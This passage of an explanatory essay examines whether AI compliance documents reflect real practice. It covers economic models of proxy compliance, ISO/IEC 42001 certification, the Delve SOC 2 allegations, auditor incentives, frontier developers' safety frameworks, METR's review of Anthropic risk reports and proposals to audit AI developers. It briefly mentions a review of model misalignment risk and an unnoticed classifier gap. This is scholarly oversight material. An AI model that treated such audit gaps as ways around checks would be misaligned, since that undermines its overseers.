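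Once drafting is equally cheap for honest and faking suppliers, only the penalty deters faking. Honesty then pays better only if the chance of detection exceeds 50/200, or 25%, or if detection stays at 15% and the penalty rises above about 333. Some suppliers would still fake. A supplier for which real practice costs 120 would lose 22 by being honest, and could profit from faking until the chance of detection reached 49%.

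Honest suppliers also suffer if hospitals become sceptical of the documents. If a document's value falls from 100 to 50, the honest supplier loses 2 while the paper-only supplier still gains 18, so the honest supplier gives up first.

The example is harsher than real life in some respects. Testing has other benefits, such as fewer double-booked operating theatres, and many managers won't sign a false statement even when it pays. Most suppliers also do some of what their policies promise, so they rarely choose between doing all of the work and doing none.

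### A model in which nobody lies

A document can be accurate even when practice is poor. Burnat and Davidson (2026) analyse this possibility in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, using a mathematical model of a vendor that sells an AI system, a customer that uses it and a regulator.

The vendor moves first. It chooses how open to inspection its system will be, which Burnat and Davidson call auditability, and how much to do to reduce harm, which they call mitigation. The customer sees both choices, decides whether to buy, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs, the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence. Auditability and monitoring both make evidence more likely:

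chance of evidence = 1 − exp(−a × auditability − b × monitoring)

The constants a and b determine how much each contributes. The vendor's expected penalty is then

expected penalty = penalty × chance of harm × (chance of evidence + strength of independent audit)

Burnat and Davidson assume that customers buy if, and only if, auditability reaches a fixed floor, such as a procurement requirement. The vendor therefore meets the floor exactly, because any further openness would cost money and give the regulator more evidence to use against it. The vendor also reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. They call the result "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

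Lock-in, the cost of switching vendors, makes this worse. A hospital that has trained all its staff on one scheduling tool gains little from discovering a fault, because it can't credibly threaten to leave. So it monitors less, which leaves the regulator with less evidence and the vendor with less reason to prevent harm.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and society would be best off if the vendor reduced it to zero.

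| Setting | Switching cost | Strength of independent audit | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The last row combines two reforms, but the audit alone would have eliminated the harm, even under high lock-in. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit strength of about 0.42 is enough to do this in the example at any switching cost, and the last row uses a strength of 1. They chose the numbers for illustration and didn't estimate them from data. The audit strength is an index, not a probability, so it is hard to say what 0.42 would mean for an actual inspectorate.

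In the signalling example, the hospital can't tell honest suppliers from the others. In Burnat and Davidson's model, vendors don't differ in hidden ways and everybody knows the risk. The customer can see how little the vendor has done but buys anyway because the vendor meets the minimum requirement. This is a fair description of a purchasing department that needs a "yes" in a box. The model fits less well where a buyer reads the answers and turns suppliers down, because such a buyer would reward mitigation directly.

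The two models also have different implications for AI drafting. In the signalling example, a document that used to be informative stops being so once it is cheap to draft. In the proxy-compliance model, the formula for mitigation doesn't include the cost of auditability. If meeting the floor became cheaper, vendors already in the market would do just as much to prevent harm, although vendors that couldn't previously afford to meet the floor might enter. The damage from cheap documents therefore depends on how much buyers learned from documents when they were expensive to produce, so a hospital that never read its suppliers' policies would lose little.

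Raising the floor increases mitigation in the model because auditability there means real openness to inspection. If customers don't monitor, the formulas in the worked example give a mitigation of 0.18 with the floor at 0.2, and 0.33 with the floor at 0.4. A longer questionnaire that a language model can fill in would presumably have no such effect.

Burnat and Davidson consider two other remedies, reporting incidents to the regulator and liability for the harm itself. Both give the vendor a reason to prevent harm that doesn't depend on records it controls. The model leaves out competition between vendors and the loss of reputation that might follow a scandal, either of which could improve the vendor's conduct. Its most hopeful result also depends on a truly independent audit. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and their clients can share an interest in looking rigorous, in which case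 the audit adds little.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that many templates draw on. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish the standard but don't issue certificates. Separate certification bodies do that, and the company normally chooses and pays the one that certifies it.

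The auditor examines the company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to control its AI. Among other things, the company needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, and a process for assessing the AI's risks and its effects on people. It also has to audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. The auditor looks at records and interviews staff, so a company that has only downloaded a policy should fail. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

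The auditor does not test the product, so certification does not establish how often the scheduling tool double-books a theatre or whether it gives some patients worse appointments. The standard sets no maximum error rate and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The company can also leave out controls that the standard lists if it justifies doing so. Two certified suppliers may therefore accept very different levels of risk. The certificate covers a stated scope, which may be one product or department, so a hospital should check that the tool it is buying is included.

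As with ISO 14001, even a flawless audit would not show whether the management system achieves its purpose. An audit can also fail to establish whether the routines exist. Much of the evidence consists of documents, such as minutes, risk registers and records of reviews, which a language model can write as easily as it can write the policy. An auditor who reads only what the client has prepared may be checking one easily produced document against another. Evidence is harder to fake when the auditor asks a programmer to open the release system and show the last release that somebody stopped.

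### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, a dispute over security certificates, not AI policies, showed what can go wrong when documents, evidence and audits come from the same supply chain. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes Delve as a compliance automation company that had quickly reached a $300 million valuation. Delve helps other companies obtain security certificates and reports, particularly SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects data. Many large American customers won't buy software from a company without a SOC 2 report.

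DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous accuser who worked for one of Delve's clients, alleged in *Delve* that the company generated auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without real checking. The main evidence is a set of files linked from a leaked spreadsheet, including 494 SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about endpoint security software appeared in 493 of these reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492.

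Several accounts overstate these results. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reported the allegation as 493 of 494 reports being "nearly identical". A shared sentence can't establish that, since two long reports may share a paragraph and differ everywhere else. DeepDelver also makes the broader claim that clients supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that the rest came from a template. The sentence counts are consistent with this claim but fall well short of proving it.

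Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that it gives auditors a draft report and access to the evidence, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It also says that its clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, so "overlap in structure and language across reports is expected". It adds that auditors supplied the report templates, and that the pre-filled policies and board minutes it gives clients are "starting points only".

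Part of this defence is sound. Companies that use the same control have little reason to describe it in different words, just as they have little reason to reword the legal passages in codes of ethics. But a SOC 2 report also states how the auditor tested each control and what the test found. Those results concern one company over one period, so nobody could know them when writing a template.

DeepDelver says that some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had filled in its own description. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a related allegation that conclusions were written before the period under audit had ended. Delve might answer that these were placeholders for the auditor to correct. In an email to clients that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive described the leaked files as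 drafts. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and asking the auditors for their working papers would settle the point. Delve's defence fails if hundreds of final reports kept the placeholder results and the auditors have no notes of any tests.

DeepDelver's account of being a client is a single, hostile source, but it includes admissions that embarrass its author. The client company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. It accepted ready-made minutes of board meetings. It also won deals with a public "trust page" that listed security measures before anyone had done any compliance work.

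When customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's AI tool used the policies to answer about 70% of the questions. The answers therefore repeated the false claim that the company had commissioned a 200-hour test by people trying to break into its systems, when it had only run an automated scan. Some customers never looked at the SOC 2 report. Others asked to see the results of the 200-hour test. That request exposed more than the report, the policies and the questionnaire had, and the company lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work.

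### The chance of 259 reports without an incident

Of the leaked SOC 2 files, 259 were Type II reports, which cover whether controls worked over a period of time, about three months according to DeepDelver. In all 259, the auditor concluded that the control for responding to security incidents could not be tested because nobody had reported an incident, and the same word was missing from that sentence every time.

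Whether this is suspicious depends on how common incidents are. If each company has a chance *r* of reporting an incident during the period, and the companies are independent of one another, then

chance that all 259 report none = (1 − *r*)^259

If *r* is 5%, the result is 0.95^259, or about 2 in a million. If *r* is 1%, it is 0.99^259, or about 7%. Over a year, a three-month rate of 5% means about 19% of companies report an incident, and a rate of 1% means about 4%. Either rate is plausible for small software companies. If "incident" means a serious breach, even 1% may be high, but a policy that counts every lost laptop or successful phishing email would produce a rate far above 5%.

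The companies may not be entirely independent either. Many start-ups use the same few cloud services, so a breach at one supplier can affect dozens of them at once, while in other periods none has a problem. This makes a run of clean reports more likely than the formula implies, so the clean record on incidents is weaker evidence than it appears.

Other results in the same files are harder to explain. All 259 reports state that there were no significant changes to the roles of key staff and that no customer had left. Start-ups often hire, lose and promote people. If only one company in ten had made such a change in three months, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about one in 700 billion. The reports also list cyber insurance as a control and say that the auditor could not test it because there had been no cyber incidents, although an auditor can check whether a company has insurance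 by asking for the policy.

These results make it very unlikely that the text in the files came from 259 separate examinations. They don't show who wrote the text, whether anyone meant to deceive, or what the signed reports contained.

### What has happened to Delve since

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech reported in April that one of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that clients including Wispr Flow and 11x had announced that they were moving to rival platforms.

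Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and said the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve offered all active customers free repeat audits, removed audit firms that did not meet its standards, and halted all automation involved in the auditors' work. It also promised direct communication between customers and their auditors.

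In the same statement, Kaushik accused the anonymous author of carrying out a cyberattack. He said that somebody had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken its internal data and presented it out of context. This may be true, and it bears on the author's motives, but it doesn't change the text of the files. The repeat audits could be more informative. If new auditors with no tie to Delve confirmed most of the earlier conclusions, the original reports would look carelessly worded but broadly right, whereas finding many controls missing would make the allegation much stronger. Kaushik reported that a significant number of customers had started repeat audits but gave no results.

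The companies that relied on the reports have a problem in either case. Some of Delve's clients handle American patients' health data, and The Tech points out that a faulty report could lead them to believe they are following the law when they are not. Their own customers may also have stopped checking, since, as Corporate Compliance Insights observes, an auditor's signature implies that nobody needs to dig deeper. When a buyer relies on a certificate instead of doing its own checks, an error in the certificate does more damage than an error in a policy the buyer never trusted.

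### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Delve says its clients can choose their own auditor or take one from its network. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of clients used one of two firms over six months. If so, those firms had a strong reason to keep Delve happy, whether or not they did anything wrong.

In another invented example, an auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from each client and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years. Failing a client in the first year costs the auditor the next four years' profit, or 40. If outsiders discover 2% of falsely favourable reports, the penalty for one has to exceed 2,000 before an honest report is more profitable. If a software platform sends the auditor a hundred clients and would take them all elsewhere after one unfavourable report, the amount at stake is a hundred times larger. Auditors also have professional standards and reputations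 to protect, but a reputation for strictness doesn't necessarily attract clients who want a certificate quickly.

Employers also choose and pay the auditors under New York City's bias-audit law. The best evidence on whether a different arrangement would help comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

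Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one with these features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
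- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had staff take their own measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many chose a passing number without measuring.

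Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference also appeared between reports by the same audit firm under the two systems, so the new incentives changed how firms reported, rather than only which firms did the audits.

Emissions at plants under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile, so the average effect was modest. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving severe penalties for extreme violations. Accurate readings put those plants at the greatest risk of such penalties.

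This is unusually good evidence, because random assignment rules out the possibility that cleaner plants chose stricter auditors. The evidence described earlier on Clean Air Act facilities and mining companies can't rule this out. The researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, so anyone copying the design can't tell from the main results how much each change contributed. Back-checks alone might have achieved most of the improvement, or none of it if auditors still depended on the plants for their fees.

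The reform would be harder to apply to AI audits than to pollution audits. A second technician can measure a chimney's smoke again and expect a similar reading. A second auditor can also repeat a bias test if given the same data, but two competent people may disagree on whether a company's risk assessment was adequate. It is hard to tie an auditor's pay to accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, and few outsiders understand the leading AI developers' systems well enough to audit them.

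The regulator in Gujarat could also act on the audit reports it received. If a SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 auditor reports a failure, the company usually faces a lost certificate and perhaps lost sales, and it may be able to try another auditor. Assigning auditors centrally would prevent that switch, but somebody would have to run the scheme and persuade companies to join without being able to choose their auditor.

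Back-checks would be easier to introduce because companies could keep their present auditors. An accreditation body, which supervises certification bodies, could pick a random sample of certified companies, send a second team to examine the same controls, and publish how often the two teams disagreed. In the signalling example, drafting became so cheap that detection had to rise from 15% to above 25%. Even if the second team caught every fake it examined and the existing checks still caught 15% of the rest, checking one certificate in ten would raise detection to only 23.5%. On the same assumptions, checking one in eight would raise it to about 25.6%.

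## Safety frameworks of the leading AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely write the rules outsiders use to judge them. Each publishes a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

A framework is at its core a conditional promise. The company picks a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and promises to test whether a model has reached the threshold and to take specified steps if it has. A hypothetical clause might read: "If a model gives a beginner substantial help in making a toxin, we will not release it until a filter blocks such requests." Someone then has to decide what counts as substantial help, run the test and, if necessary, hold back a product that the sales staff may already have announced.

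### How the frameworks came to share a form

The early pressure on AI developers was political, and they could refuse it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and twelve developers then published safety frameworks.

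*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes the duties that two jurisdictions have since attached to these documents. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and reassess it at least once a year. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material modification, to publish the new text and a justification.

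Some of this legal wording already appears in the developers' documents. The promise about updates in Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework follows the California act almost word for word. This does little harm, because every large developer has the same duty. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so companies whose frameworks have the same form may hold back very different models.

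### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

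Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Developers have good reasons not to publish details of their defences against theft, so the 17% is weak evidence of how secure the weights are. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have less to protect.

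The scope of the commitments makes a low score even harder to interpret. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that had built no such model could argue that the commitments did not apply to it. Null compliance under New York City's bias-audit law presents the same difficulty.

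A high score doesn't show that signing the White House commitments changed what a company did. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangerous abilities anyway, and there was no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. Wang and colleagues accept that the effect of signing is unclear. They recommend more precise commitments, and public reports from each company on what it has done to meet them, for example after six months.

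### What changes when a company revises its framework

A company can also change a promise instead of keeping it. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks except three that could not be retrieved. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced individual commitments from each version to the next.

Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things:

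- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a result

Replacing "we will test every model" with "we may test every model" is a material change, whereas replacing "test" with "evaluate" presumably isn't.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn of each change. Some accounts identified the change and its direction. Others were vague, for example saying that procedural commitments had changed without saying how. The strict standard treats vague and missing accounts of a change as undisclosed, and the lenient standard treats only missing ones that way:

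strict rate = (118 missing + 134 vague) / 392 material changes = 64%

lenient rate = 118 missing / 392 material changes = 30%

All 392 changes come from eight revisions that companies explained in prose or in a list. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu left their 88 material changes out of the rates. Counting them as undisclosed would raise the rates to 71% and 43%. The 392 also exclude Anthropic's five revisions with redlines, which are marked-up copies that show every alteration. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found only five material changes, all visible in the redline.

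Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version dropped the number and the dates, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its framework reduced this to a clause that left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not include the change among the 12 items in its changelog.

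Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. That percentage leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, about 230 changes loosened the frameworks and about 250 tightened or added to them, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. (Counting changes doesn't measure their importance, of course, and one lost threshold may matter more than ten new promises to publish something.)

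The difference in disclosure is harder to dismiss. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakened commitments went undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthened ones, and the undisclosed share was higher for weakened commitments in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not infer intent. Companies may be playing down bad news, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would suggest, or the people who write changelogs may be keener to mention what they have added.

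The exact rates depend on judgement. Zhu coded the changes with help from AI models, and no second person coded them independently. When other models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu on whether an account was clear or vague, but agreed in 94% of cases on whether it pointed to the change at all. The rates also fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted whole sections of a document instead of single commitments.

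The new legal duties have had no visible effect on disclosure so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the California act took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. A company can satisfy either regime with a general explanation of its changes. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

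Keeping old versions public may be at least as important as the list of changes, because anyone who has both versions can mark the differences in seconds. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can no longer check its changelog against them. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a file with an altered one under the same label, although only two of the alterations were material.

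### METR's check of an Anthropic report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports on the dangers of its current models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed parts of them. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument, made in its February report, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about the use of its model and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and updated its review to match.

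A more consequential disagreement concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its August report, the company called the effect significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold set in its policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its investigation.

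METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

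Both descriptions fit a figure of 1.97. But a reader of only the public report could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was still short of its threshold, while the private version showed that the company wasn't sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR could make this point partly because the threshold contained a number. It would have been much harder to say what Anthropic had got wrong with a threshold like Google DeepMind's revised one.

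Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, but did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

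METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Early that November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work and Anthropic's own forecasts may both have influenced this change.

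Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say where redactions affected its findings, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report.

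A review with fewer redactions can still reveal less if the reviewers had less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find a weak argument or a contradiction in it, but they have little chance of finding evidence that the company left out.

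### The resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thinks AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that the problem is their culture, not a missing rule.

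Robinson criticizes OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

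If Robinson is right, OpenAI could follow its framework in every detail and still have such failures, because learning from accidents requires that some happen first. That would be means–ends decoupling. An essay by one former employee can't establish how often the failures happen or whether a slower company would avoid them. Still, few people are better placed to compare OpenAI's safety reports with the work behind them, and outsiders can't test the company's general assurance.

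In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and assigned its work to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. The two accounts may describe much the same arrangement. It is unclear from either account whether those leaders can delay a launch, which matters more than whether they form a team.

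### Delays and added safeguards

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, judged that the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain. Their effect is hard to determine partly because nobody can observe what a developer would have done without a framework. Developers have, however, explicitly linked some decisions to their frameworks.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards that its policy required above that threshold. Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under the Preparedness Framework, and added the corresponding safeguards.

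Neither company had proof that its model was dangerous, so both could have argued that the threshold didn't apply yet. Their decisions are fairly good evidence that the frameworks influenced practice, but weaker evidence about whether a company would cancel a profitable product if its framework required it, since both products went on sale.

A delay is harder to attribute to a framework. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released it in August. Companies also postpone products for commercial reasons, and outsiders have only Altman's explanation for this delay. The News International's article on Robinson's resignation describes OpenAI as pausing training at the time, which would be a bigger sacrifice than delaying a release. Its significance depends on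 which training stopped, for how long and why.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, in this case about chemical and biological weapons. This policy–practice decoupling was apparently unintended, and checking the wording of Anthropic's framework would not have revealed it.

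But Anthropic reported the gap itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the August report contained much new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, assuming it hadn't left out the worst. A company that published such reports only to reassure people would probably have omitted the gap. The same report contains both this unusually candid admission and the factor-of-two sentence that METR found inadequate.

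### A proposal to audit the developers

METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed in January that outside experts routinely verify leading developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally. They would address misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

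Auditors would need several kinds of non-public information:

- the internals of the models and details of how the company trains them
- how the company divides its computing power among projects
- records of how it makes decisions about safety
- interviews with staff

How much material auditors received would depend on the scope of the audit and the confidence it was supposed to provide. A few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the company can't share directly, though the auditors would need some way to check the summary.

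Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | A baseline for all leading developers, matching the best current practice |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
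| 3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Research and trials, since it is not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and trials, since it is not yet feasible |

Even under this proposal, the public might see only a summary or a redacted report. The company's board and executives would receive the full version, and in some cases regulators would too. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, much as they have to trust METR, but an official outside the company might get to examine the evidence. That would be a substantial improvement if the official had the expertise to understand it.

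The auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs with the companies they had audited. How to pay them remains a problem, as with other auditors whose clients choose them. Brundage and colleagues warn that the audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and want a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and could gain work from the proposal. Its details therefore deserve close scrutiny, though few other people seem to know enough to write them.

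Audit conclusions would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to a model. They should also lapse when a company revises its framework. As Zhu points out, an auditor who compares a company's conduct only with the current text will accept every undisclosed change as the new baseline. If OpenAI's auditors read only the second version of its framework, they would find no broken promise about government access, because that version no longer contains the promise.

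## How to tell whether oversight is real

A good compliance programme counts in a company's favour when US prosecutors decide whether to charge the company and how large a fine to seek. In *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), the US Department of Justice therefore instructs them to find out whether a company has a "paper program" or one that it has put into effect, staffed, reviewed and revised. Prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

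Many of the detailed questions prosecutors may ask concern past events, such as whether the company has stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected, whether it has turned down their requests for money, and whether anyone has lost a bonus for breaking the rules. The Department of Justice also suggests that companies test a whistleblower hotline by following a report from start to finish. Its questions on AI include which controls keep a tool to its intended purpose, what baseline of human decision-making the company compares the AI with, and how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with the company's values.

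On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced a memo that adds to this guidance for companies that develop or use AI. It directs prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the AI system did, according to Rob Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026). The memo singles out zero data retention, where the supplier of a model does not store prompts and answers. It tells prosecutors to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A company that handles patients' data may have good privacy reasons for choosing zero data retention, but it then needs another record, such as a log of every booking the tool changed, with the patients' names left out.

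According to the memo quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do "not by themselves establish effectiveness". Misconduct doesn't prove that a programme failed, either. Detecting the problem early enough to fix and report it can strongly support a finding that the programme worked. A company that recorded and corrected a failure may therefore be better placed than one with no recorded failures.

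The memo creates no new legal obligations and doesn't prescribe how to keep records. It does describe a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight as informative. Six AI companies signed that accord in September, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Prosecutors can also compel a company to hand over documents, which a customer can't do. Because the questions are public, a company can ask a language model to draft good answers to all of them.

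### How much a reader can learn from documents

Most outsiders see only what a company has written. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge such texts. The researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems, including tools for hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the EU's AI Act, such as the one on human oversight, and the researchers steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards a violation. Three members of a team of six legal experts then scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply.

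The experts agreed only moderately. Their agreement score was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One credit-scoring excerpt received a 1 from one expert and a 5 from the other two. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one much stricter than the rest and one more lenient. Without them, the score rose to 0.786.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models tested, came within one point of the experts' median score on all but seven excerpts. Another model, o3 mini, often scored too high, rating 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably match the experts more closely.

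The companies did not exist, so neither the experts nor the models could check whether they did what their documentation described. A compliance score of 5 means the system would probably comply if the documentation were true. The experts gave the excerpts a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5, so a cheap model could already write documentation that specialists thought a large company might give its assessors.

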